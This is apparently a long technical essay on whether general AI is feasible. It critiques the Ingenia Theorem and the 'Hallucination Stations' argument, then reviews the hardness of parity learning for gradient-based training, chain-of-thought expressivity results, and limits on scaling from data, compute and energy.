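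Assuming that secure ciphers exist fills the gap more easily. Suppose x is a message and y is one bit of its encryption under a secret key. If the cipher is secure, no efficient method can learn to predict y noticeably better than chance, however long a program it returns. Hirahara notes that Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory, pointed out in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions lead to results of this kind. The limit on program length is therefore a flaw in this particular proof and doesn't suggest that everything is learnable. However, the cryptographic version is open to the same objection as the original.

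### Human behaviour is one distribution among many

Nothing in the formal problem requires D to be a distribution of human behaviour. In the first step of the reduction, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including Hirahara's locked answers. A method counts as solving AI-by-Learning only if it succeeds on all of them, provided that a short enough program exists. Guerzhoy therefore objects that the proof establishes a different claim from the one van Rooij and colleagues announce:

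- **What the proof establishes:** for every efficient learning method, there is some distribution on which it fails.
- **What the conclusion requires:** there is one distribution, that of human behaviour, on which every efficient learning method fails.

The second statement does not follow from the first. Similarly, even if every key fails to open at least one door, every door may still have a key that opens it.

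One way to test the objection is to apply the proof to image labelling, with photographs as the situations and labels such as "cat" or "bus" as the behaviours. The proof applies unchanged, so by the same reasoning it would be infeasible to learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. Yet in 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet chose the right label out of 1,000 on its first guess about 60% of the time, when random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. Guerzhoy's simplest example is sorting dark images from bright ones, which would also be intractable according to the proof. A program can do this by comparing the average brightness of an image's pixels with a threshold, which it can learn from a modest number of labelled images.

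The same goes for some human behaviour. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice would match a person's move roughly 3% of the time. The chess network Maia, trained on human games, matched people's moves up to 52.9% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues are concerned with general intelligence rather than a narrow domain like chess, but their proof doesn't use that difference.

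They nevertheless conclude that any AI built in practice will "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". They reason that developers use efficient methods, or stop slow ones early, and that no such method solves AI-by-Learning. But a method that doesn't solve a problem in general can still solve a particular instance of it.

They add that such systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". This can be true of a system that is nearly always right. For example, 100 bits can encode about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different situations, so a system that errs in only 0.1% of them errs in about 10²⁷.

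They also extend the result to separate abilities such as language and perception. They argue that engineers who could efficiently model each ability and efficiently combine the models could efficiently model all of cognition, which they say the theorem rules out. Even if the theorem did rule this out, the argument would show only that building the models or combining them is hard, not that any particular ability is hard to learn.

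### Why fixing the distribution does not repair the proof

Replacing "any distribution" with "the distribution of human behaviour" would not repair the proof, because an efficient method would then certainly exist. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program A behaves as people do, so a method that ignores all data and prints A solves the problem immediately. Nobody knows how to write this method, so it doesn't help engineers, but its existence makes "no efficient method exists" false for any single distribution.

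A hardness theorem therefore needs a whole family of distributions, large enough that no method can have the answer built in. The family might contain all the ways people could behave, in every possible culture. To prove that this family is hard to learn, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to determine which distributions belong to it, and then show that some of them are hard to learn. Guerzhoy regards the lack of such a definition as one of two basic barriers to repairing the proof.

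Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that human behaviour includes hard cases, since they point out that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. A person can encrypt a message with a secure cipher, but if the key is part of the situation, the learner can see it too and only has to learn how the cipher works. If only one person knows the key, other people would not produce the same encrypted message, so an AGI does not need to guess it.

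The difficult cases would be rules that people share and follow but cannot state. In grammar, for example, native English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", although few could explain why. Language models have learned many such rules from text, though the rules could have been as hard to infer from examples as random keys. Other shared rules of human behaviour might be harder to learn, but nobody has identified a set of them and shown that it has the structure the proof needs.

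### Easy instances of hard problems

Guerzhoy compares the situation with satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-hard, but it becomes easy if every condition involves at most two statements, a special case called 2-SAT.

Suppose someone planning a dinner has these conditions:

- Anna or Ben comes.
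- If Anna comes, Ben comes.
- If Ben comes, Carla comes.

If Ben stays home, the first condition requires Anna to come, and the second then requires Ben to come, which is a contradiction. So Ben must come, and so must Carla. Adding the condition "Ben and Carla do not both come" would make the dinner impossible. Under each condition, one decision can force another, so a program only has to follow these chains, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the list.

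The chain stops at a condition with three statements, such as "Anna, Ben or Carla comes". If Anna stays away, the program still has to choose between Ben and Carla, and may have to return later and try the other. With many such conditions, the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially.

The NP-hardness of SAT is therefore no evidence that a particular collection of planning problems is hard. They might all be 2-SAT problems, which are easy. To show that they are hard, someone would have to reduce a known hard problem to that collection. Human behaviour might similarly be an easy part of AI-by-Learning or a hard one, and the Ingenia Theorem does not show which.

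### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

The other barrier that Guerzhoy identifies is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preferences. Whether a learning system can acquire human behaviour depends on how well its bias suits that behaviour, so a proof about the system would have to account for that bias.

The no-free-lunch theorems show why bias matters so much. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely inputs, each labelled 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. A learner sees 1,000 labelled examples, which cover at most half the inputs. The examples give no information about the labels of the other inputs, so on average the learner gets half of those wrong. Its expected error over all the inputs is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

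This is an average over every way the coins could have landed, so at least one particular labelling gives this learner an expected error of ¼ or more. Let p be the probability that its error on that labelling exceeds 1/8. The error is never more than 1, so

¼ ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8,

which means that p is at least 1/7. The same argument works for any number of examples m and 2m inputs. Every learner, however clever, thus has a distribution on which it does badly with that many examples, although a perfect rule exists. David Wolpert proved a broader version in 1996. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learner does equally well on inputs it has not seen.

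These results hold because most labellings follow no pattern, and they do not depend on computing time or on any unproven conjecture. The Ingenia Theorem instead requires that a short program exist, which guarantees a pattern, and the difficulty is the computation needed to find it. In both cases, however, the distribution that defeats a learner can depend on the learner. A learner that looks first for differences in brightness will quickly learn to sort dark images from bright ones but may fail on equations that combine many bits, while Gaussian elimination is good at such equations and poor at sorting the images.

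The Ingenia Theorem covers every efficient learner, whatever its inductive bias, but it shows only that each one fails somewhere. A learner whose bias suits human behaviour could fail on Hirahara's locked answers and still learn everything needed for AGI.

### Protein folding

Some problems that are hard in general have turned out to be easier in the cases that occur in nature. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. In the 1990s theorists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models of folding. But in 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural-network system from DeepMind, achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind test of structure prediction, and for many proteins its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory experiments. It had learned from the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined,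 and it also used information from related proteins.

AlphaFold 2 did not contradict the hardness proofs, because it does not find the best shape for every possible chain. Evolution has favoured natural proteins that fold quickly, since a chain that could not reliably reach a stable shape would often be useless or harmful to the cell. Most proteins fold within seconds or minutes in the cell, which was evidence that these instances of the problem were easier.

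Human behaviour might be easy to learn for a similar reason, though this success does not show that it is. Languages and customs survive only if each generation can learn them. A language that children could not learn would die with its last adult speakers. The behaviour that people pass on by teaching and imitation has therefore been selected for being learnable, at least by a child's brain.

### The objection from children

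Children learn human-like behaviour as they grow up, using brains with limited computing power. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child is an efficient learner of human behaviour. This contradicts the conclusion that no efficient method can learn human behaviour. It is still consistent with the Ingenia Theorem, because children would presumably fail on Hirahara's locked answers.

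The best reply is that evolution had already done most of the search for a brain that can learn in this way, and a child only completes it. On this view, the whole search, including evolution, took enormous resources, and an engineer who doesn't start with a newborn's brain would have to repeat it.

The reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the theorem was supposed to prove, because it implies that a learner with the right starting point can acquire human behaviour efficiently. The remaining question is how hard it is to find such a starting point, which the Ingenia Theorem does not address.

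The starting point may not need to be large. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying two bits, or roughly 750 megabytes in total. The weights of a language model with 375 billion parameters take up about a thousand times as much at two bytes each. A short description can still be very hard to find, as the search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs showed, so we cannot infer from the genome's size how much searching evolution had to do. But its size does limit how much of a child's later behaviour can be inherited in detail, and it does not contain the vocabulary of English or the rules of chess.

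Van Rooij might not accept that evolution explains the child's success, since she and three colleagues wrote a 2020 article titled *How intractability spans the cognitive and evolutionary levels of explanation*. But if finding a human-like mind were intractable for evolution too, it would be puzzling that people exist. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who holds this view must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds the first easier to believe.

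That choice leaves out a third possibility. A problem can be intractable in general while the instance that evolution had to solve was manageable, just as a planner can have an easy list of conditions to satisfy even though SAT is NP-hard. People could then exist without P = NP or a miracle. Guerzhoy uses the same distinction against the Ingenia Theorem.

Comparisons with children can also be used to argue against language models. In a 2023 *New York Times* article, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors contrasted ChatGPT with a young child, who acquires language quickly "from minuscule data". Guerzhoy suggests reading this as a claim that people can learn language because of innate structure, while language models cannot reach the human level from any feasible amount of data. The contrast could support the claim that one method is intractable, but not that every method is, because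 children do learn language.

### Learning without examples of human behaviour

Children also ask questions, try things out and get corrected, whereas the formal problem gives the learner only samples from D. Such interaction can make learning much easier. In 1987 Dana Angluin proved that a learner can efficiently identify any finite-state machine, a simple kind of program with a fixed number of internal states, if it can choose which inputs to ask about and receives a counterexample whenever its proposed machine is wrong. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can do this for every machine from random examples alone. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method, but their proof does not cover methods that receive other kinds of information.

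An AGI also does not have to behave as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their result to human-like and human-level systems, but their formal problem concerns only how closely a program matches human behaviour. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess far above human level from the rules and games against itself, without any examples of human play. Developers now train language models partly in a similar way, by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. This may not work for tasks whose results a program cannot check. Even so, a valid proof that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn from examples would not rule out a human-level system trained by other means.

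### The state of the dispute

Guerzhoy's full critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem two years earlier. No published reply from van Rooij and colleagues has been found. The central objection is that the reduction takes an arbitrary distribution and treats it as human behaviour, which anyone can confirm by reading the proof.

Guerzhoy concedes that nobody has proved that learning human-level behaviour is tractable, and he doubts that a proof will come soon. If anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, he expects that to happen before anyone proves that such a system is possible. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore still be right that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn, but they would need a different argument, based on some feature of human behaviour that makes it hard to learn. Their current proof does not use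 any such feature.

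## Tasks that gradient-based training cannot learn efficiently

Theorists have proved limits on gradient-based training, and their proofs avoid the main flaw in the Ingenia Theorem. The proofs specify the task, the method and the information the method receives, but leave open whether other methods would succeed. The best-studied task is parity learning.

### Parity learning

Suppose someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of d bits. Each example is a random string with a label, which is 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The learner sees labelled examples and has to predict the labels of new strings. For example, if the chosen positions are the first and third of three, the strings 110 and 011 have label 1, and 111 has label 0.

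Gaussian elimination finds the hidden positions easily. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is in the subset and 0 if not, and define s₂ and s₃ in the same way. In arithmetic that keeps track only of odd and even, so that 1 + 1 = 0, the three examples give

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ possible subsets, but 110 random examples identify the right one with probability above 99.9%, and the calculation takes about a million steps. This method works only if the labels are correct. If a random tenth of them are wrong, the equations contradict one another, and nobody knows any efficient method for finding the right subset.

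### Why the gradient barely depends on the hidden subset

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a small neural network on random parities, where the task is to tell whether a randomly chosen subset of the input bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. With the right weights, the network could have computed any of these parities. But its accuracy fell as the number of input bits increased, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training.

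To see why, write the labels as −1 for odd and +1 for even, and let h(x) be the correct label for the string x. If the network outputs p(x) and the loss is ½(p(x) − h(x))², then the rate of change of the average loss with respect to one weight is

average of p(x) × g(x) − average of h(x) × g(x),

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the second average depends on the hidden subset.

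Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so the average of their product is zero. Geometrically, the 2ᵈ possible parities are perpendicular directions, and g has only a limited length to divide among them. The squares of its averages with all the parities add up to no more than the average of g(x)². The mean square over all subsets is therefore at most that amount divided by 2ᵈ. Adding up over all the weights gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved:

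variance of the gradient across hidden subsets ≤ G²/2ᵈ

Here G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output, which measures how strongly the output responds to the weights. For 100 bits, the square root of 1/2¹⁰⁰ is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, so changing the hidden subset typically shifts the gradient by less than a quadrillionth of G. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits and would usually lose a difference that small. The bound holds for every network design, so adding layers or width does not help.

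### Statistical queries

The bound is closely related to an older result by the computer scientist Michael Kearns. In his statistical-query model, a learner cannot see individual examples and only queries the average of some quantity over all of them, such as how often the first bit equals the label. Each answer may be off by a small tolerance τ. Training on averaged gradients fits this model because each step amounts to one such query per weight.

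Kearns proved that no learner of this kind can learn parities efficiently. For a query whose values lie between −1 and 1, at most 1/τ² parities can shift the answer by more than the tolerance τ. If the target is any other parity, the learner can receive the same uninformative answer. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of the roughly 10³⁰ parities, so the learner may need about 10²⁴ queries. The proof does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven conjecture.

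This limit depends on the learner receiving only approximate averages. Gaussian elimination avoids it by combining individual examples. Whether the limit applies to training on small batches is less clear. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 bound does not prove that such training must fail, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the hidden subset from the gradients on individual random inputs. Theorists have built specially designed networks that learn parity this way in polynomial time. The proofs of failure also allow the errors in the gradient to be chosen to hide the signal, whereas real rounding errors are not chosen that way. But the networks that people actually use also fail on large parities in experiments, so the theory seems to identify the right cause.

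These results cover a randomly chosen parity, so one particular parity could still be easy to learn. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer, trained using gradients with a little added noise, fail to learn any fixed parity over enough bits. A theorem of this kind can cover a single parity only if it is limited to specified training methods.

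### Training on intermediate steps

Gradient-based training can learn parity if the examples include intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already seen something similar with images. Each example was a group of pictures, each showing a sloping line, and the label indicated whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Training on this label alone made no progress once the groups were large enough. Training that also used a label for each picture succeeded in an eighth as many iterations.

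Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn parity efficiently when it is trained on intermediate results. They split a parity of k hidden bits into a tree. The first level gives the parity of each of k/2 pairs of hidden bits, the next level combines those results in pairs, and so on up to the answer. If the training data contain all these values, and the network receives the correct earlier values while it learns each later one, a single gradient step is enough.

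The reason is that each step has few possible explanations. A hidden subset of 32 bits out of 64 could be any of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets, but a value on the first level depends on one of only 2,016 pairs. As the number of bits d grows, the part of the gradient that points to the right pair therefore shrinks roughly as 1/d² instead of exponentially, so a moderate number of examples can reveal it.

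The experiments used 100,000 examples of this size. A network trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately. A network trained on the steps, but working from its own earlier outputs, got some steps right but never did better than guessing on the final answer, because its errors accumulated. The network that received correct earlier values solved the task, as did one that filtered out unreliable steps.

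Every case uses gradients to learn the same function, but the supervision differs. Writing down the parity of the right pairs requires knowing which bits are in the subset, so the intermediate steps reveal the subset piece by piece. Kim and Suzuki's network also had the rule for combining two bits built in. Their theorem does not show that a transformer can discover a hidden parity from final answers by reasoning longer.

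### When nobody supplies the steps

Whether reinforcement learning can make up for missing intermediate steps depends on the reward, according to *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025). A simplified transformer learns parity in one update if it is rewarded for each correct step. Developers often reward a model only for a correct final answer. With that reward, parity remains hard to learn because the reward contains very little information about which input bits determine the parity.

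Final-answer rewards can still work if the model has already been trained on some worked solutions. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of all 50 bits in a string. A quarter of the training examples showed the running parity after every bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than 10 million examples, the model's most likely response was still a short guess that was right half the time. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%.

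Reinforcement learning worked quickly because the model was right more often when it wrote out the steps. Before this training, it wrote them out in about 25% of its sampled responses, and those responses were correct, while its short guesses were right half the time. Correct responses therefore made up about 62.5% of the total, and 40% of those included the steps. A model trained on its own correct responses would write out the steps 40% of the time after one round, 57% after two and 73% after three. Tsilivis and colleagues proved, for a simpler model, that this process succeeds as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare in the original data.

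Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model almost never produces a correct chain of steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes this failure on a task that chains small parities together. Fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve the task, because the chance of finding a full solution was exponentially small. Showing the model part of the solution and having it complete the rest made the task learnable.

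Once a model has learned to solve a problem by writing out the steps, it may be able to do without them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified transformer on a hidden parity with all the steps, then removed the steps one at a time. They proved that the network ends up giving the right answer for every possible input without writing any steps. Training only on final answers is believed to be unable to find those weights efficiently, so whether a gradient method can do so seems to depend on whether training starts with the steps. In experiments on related tasks, such as keeping a running total that wraps around like the hours on a clock, networks that had dropped the steps did noticeably worse on unfamiliar kinds of input than those that still wrote them out.

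### Fixed depth and written reasoning

Parity is hard to learn, even though a shallow transformer with the right weights can express it by counting the 1s. Transformers cannot express some other tasks at all if they have to answer immediately, because they have a fixed number of layers and perform only that many rounds of computation before producing a token, however long the input is.

Theorists compare a transformer that works without intermediate steps to a circuit of fixed depth. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, every problem such a transformer can solve is in TC⁰.

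Suppose five coloured cups stand in a row and someone swaps pairs of them many times. Following the cups one swap at a time is easy, but theorists believe that no fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can work out the final order for arbitrarily long lists of swaps. If they are right, no transformer that answers immediately can do it either. But a transformer that writes down the new order after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time.

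Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the later results. For an input of length n:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more than with none |
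| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer with unlimited memory can |

The limits in the first two rows matter only if TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems. Most theorists think it is, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. The limits also concern inputs of unbounded length, so a particular model might track twenty swaps in one pass and fail at two thousand.

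The last three rows show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and parity is a reason not to assume it will. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps may take too much compute in practice. But the fixed-depth limit applies to transformers that answer without generating intermediate steps. Reasoning models generate these steps, so the limit does not apply to current systems as a whole.

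### Sikka and Sikka's argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much broader conclusion from the amount of computation a transformer performs. Attention, which lets each token draw on the others, takes roughly N² × d operations for N tokens, where d is now the number of values representing each token. The total does not depend on how hard the question is. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations in a small Llama model for any prompt of 17 tokens.

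They infer that a language model cannot carry out a task that requires more computation than this, or check another system's solution to such a task. They claim as a theorem that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N, a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" in its response.

The argument correctly assumes that no machine can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires, but the theorem does not follow. Its proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n². This does not show that any particular task is one of those problems, or that a faster method would fail on every instance. For example, multiplying two 10 × 10 matrices takes 1,000 multiplications by the usual method, and the small Llama model does about a hundred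 million times as many operations on a short prompt.

Several of their examples also do not exceed the limit they set. Two n × n matrices take up about 2n² tokens of the prompt, so N² is about 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ steps needed to multiply them. The number of strings of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens is nᵏ, which takes a few multiplications to compute, but they claim that a model cannot give this number because listing the strings takes exponential time. To check that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare, while a standard method that builds up the best routes through smaller groups of cities takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps. For many other tasks, including subset-sum, checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one.

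One of Sikka and Sikka's two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape the limit is that each step still has the same complexity. This confuses the computation in one step with that in the whole process, since a model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 times. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a polynomial number of steps is enough for any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, whether the computer needs n³ steps or n¹⁰.

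The other reason given is that many tasks need far more reasoning tokens than a model has. This is often true. At one token per multiplication, multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices would take a million tokens, and two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices would take a billion. But this is a resource limit, and external tools remove it for tasks like these. A model can write a short program, and a laptop will multiply the larger pair in under a second.

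Parity may also be less of an obstacle when a model can use tools. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) discusses systems in which a language model proposes programs and a computer runs them to check whether they fit the examples. A model trained on text about Gaussian elimination could solve the 100-bit problem by proposing a program that uses it, although gradient steps on the same examples would not solve it.

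Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems and groups of models can do more than one model alone. This weakens their claim about agents, because agents commonly run programs. Their argument still holds for a single model with a limited number of tokens and no tools, which cannot do very long calculations. Tasks that take exponential time, such as listing all 100-bit strings, are infeasible even with tools, but people can't do them either.

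### The perceptron

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about an early kind of neural network. Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s, and many people expected a great deal from it. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold.

The simplest example of a perceptron's limits is the parity of two bits. Suppose a perceptron with weights a and b outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold t. To compute parity, it must output 0 for the input 00, so t is at least 0. It must output 1 for 10 and 01, so a and b are each greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so it also outputs 1 for 11, where it should output 0. No choice of weights and threshold computes parity, so training cannot find one. Minsky and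 Papert proved more general results, including that a perceptron whose inputs come from detectors can compute the parity of a whole image only if at least one detector takes the whole image as input.

A network with a second layer can solve the two-bit problem. One unit detects whether at least one bit is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit fires if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute more, but nobody then had a good way to train them. They also guessed that extending their theory to such networks would be sterile. Many readers thought the book's criticism applied to neural networks in general, and it contributed to a loss of interest and funding in the United States. In the 1980s researchers showed that gradient-based training could find useful weights in networks with several layers, including weights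 for small parity problems.

The theorems are correct, but it was a mistake to extend them from one-layer networks to all neural networks. In their expanded 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert rightly questioned whether success on small problems would carry over to large ones. It does not for parity, where training fails at around 30 bits even though a two-layer network can represent the solution.

### Whether general intelligence requires these tasks

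People can work out whether a row of 30 coins has an odd number of heads through a chain of intermediate steps, checking one coin at a time, but not from a brief glance. Finding a hidden subset of 100 bits from examples is far harder, and almost anyone would fail without pen and paper. With those and knowledge of Gaussian elimination, a patient person could do it in a few days, since it takes roughly 5,000 additions of rows up to 100 bits long. A machine with the same abilities would need to know or discover the method and carry it out, but it would not need to learn the answer through small adjustments to its weights.

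Parity is also unusual because partial knowledge does not improve predictions. Someone who has identified 49 of 50 hidden positions still predicts the label no better than chance. In most things people learn, partial knowledge helps. A child who knows half the words in a sentence can often guess what it means, and a doctor who recognises some of the signs of a disease can do better than chance at diagnosing it. When partial knowledge improves predictions, gradient-based training can make progress in small steps.

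Original research is probably the strongest example for critics of gradient-based training. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps that nobody has written down, with ten plausible options at each step and no way to tell whether a step is right until the end. Only one in 10²⁰ chains would succeed, so a reward for the final result would almost never arrive. But people could not find such a proof by trial and error either. They look for special cases, check partial results and borrow ideas from related problems, all of which provide information before the end.

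A critic who wants to use the parity results to argue against AGI would have to identify a task that people can do but that gives a learner no useful signal until it fully succeeds. The critic would also have to show that written steps, worked examples and programs do not make the task easier for a machine. None of the hardness results for parity or fixed-depth transformers identifies such a task.

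## Data, computation and energy as limits on current training

Even if gradient-based training can teach a model everything that general intelligence requires, it may need more resources than developers can get. Critics who expect this limit accept that models improve with size and data, but think developers will run out of text, chips, electricity or money before they reach AGI.

### The scaling law

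The best-known formula for the returns to scale comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in predicting the next token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next token isn't always predictable. The other two terms are the reducible error, one due to the model's limited size and the other to its limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents α and β at 0.34 and 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

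The most efficient way to use additional computation shrinks both terms at the same rate, so halving the reducible error means halving each term. Halving A/N^0.34 takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving B/D^0.28 takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much data. Multiplying the two gives about 91 times the computation.

Later work lowered this figure. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, recovered data from 240 of the original training runs and obtained a noticeably larger β.

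| Fit | α | β | Parameters to halve the error | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 7.7 times | 11.9 times | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.3 times | 6.6 times | 49 times |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the discrepancy to a problem with the original fitting procedure and to rounding in the published numbers. It supports the practical advice to increase parameters and data in about equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had tested this advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on far less text, and outperformed it on most tests.

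The advice minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train a smaller model on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, was trained on about 650 tokens for every parameter active at one time.

### Diminishing returns and intractability

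Under the 2022 fit, halving the reducible error twice takes about 8,300 times the computation, and halving it three times takes about 760,000 times. This growth is steep but polynomial, since the computation needed to bring the reducible error down to ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^6.5, or (1/ε)^5.6 with the corrected exponents. Learning theorists count a method as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, so this method is efficient by their standard.

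A budget that runs out before the third halving is a resource limit. The formula also does not cover larger or harder problems, and a proof of intractability would have to. It is a curve fitted to experiments, so it could stop holding at scales nobody has tried.

The loss also does not measure ability directly. With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 3%. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, but Chinchilla did worse in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

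Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but loss is a poor measure of particular abilities, partly because it is averaged over every token and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult deduction, and a better model raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.0045. A model can therefore gain an important ability with hardly any change in its loss, or lower its loss without gaining the ability. Nobody knows what loss would correspond to AGI, or whether any would. These laws also cover only pre-training, and developers now get part of their improvement from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason longer before answering.

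### How much text is left

Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers kept training small models on extra text.

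The forum post *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* cites 2024 reports from the technology publication The Information that AI companies were running out of high-quality data, and that synthetic data made one new OpenAI model too similar to its predecessors. The post also describes a way around the problem, which was to have models "think" for longer, as OpenAI's o1 did.

Developers have several other ways to stretch the supply of data. In experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on fresh text. Images and video add more material. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so good tasks with reliable checks become the scarce resource. Developers also now use synthetic data in significant amounts, as the K2 Team did in pre-training.

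The sceptic in *Will scaling work?*, a 2023 dialogue by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, claims that developers have 100,000 times too little data, and that repetition, images and better algorithms cannot close the gap. But any such figure depends on how low the loss must go before a model has general intelligence, which nobody knows. It also assumes that developers would pursue general intelligence by predicting ever more text. The shortage of text is a good reason to expect that approach to reach a limit, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of methods that generate their own training data.

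### Chips, electricity and money

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, a roughly fourfold increase per year. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders have to estimate them. In a 2024 study of chips, power, data and communication delays, Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit and chips the next.

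That would be 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the scaling law holds that far, this increase would cut the reducible error by about 60%, or 66% with the corrected exponents. In *mp's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter who expects a great deal from scaling similarly predicts 100 to 400 times more computation by 2029–2031 than the models of late 2025 used. The commenter expects a slowdown after that if AGI has not arrived.

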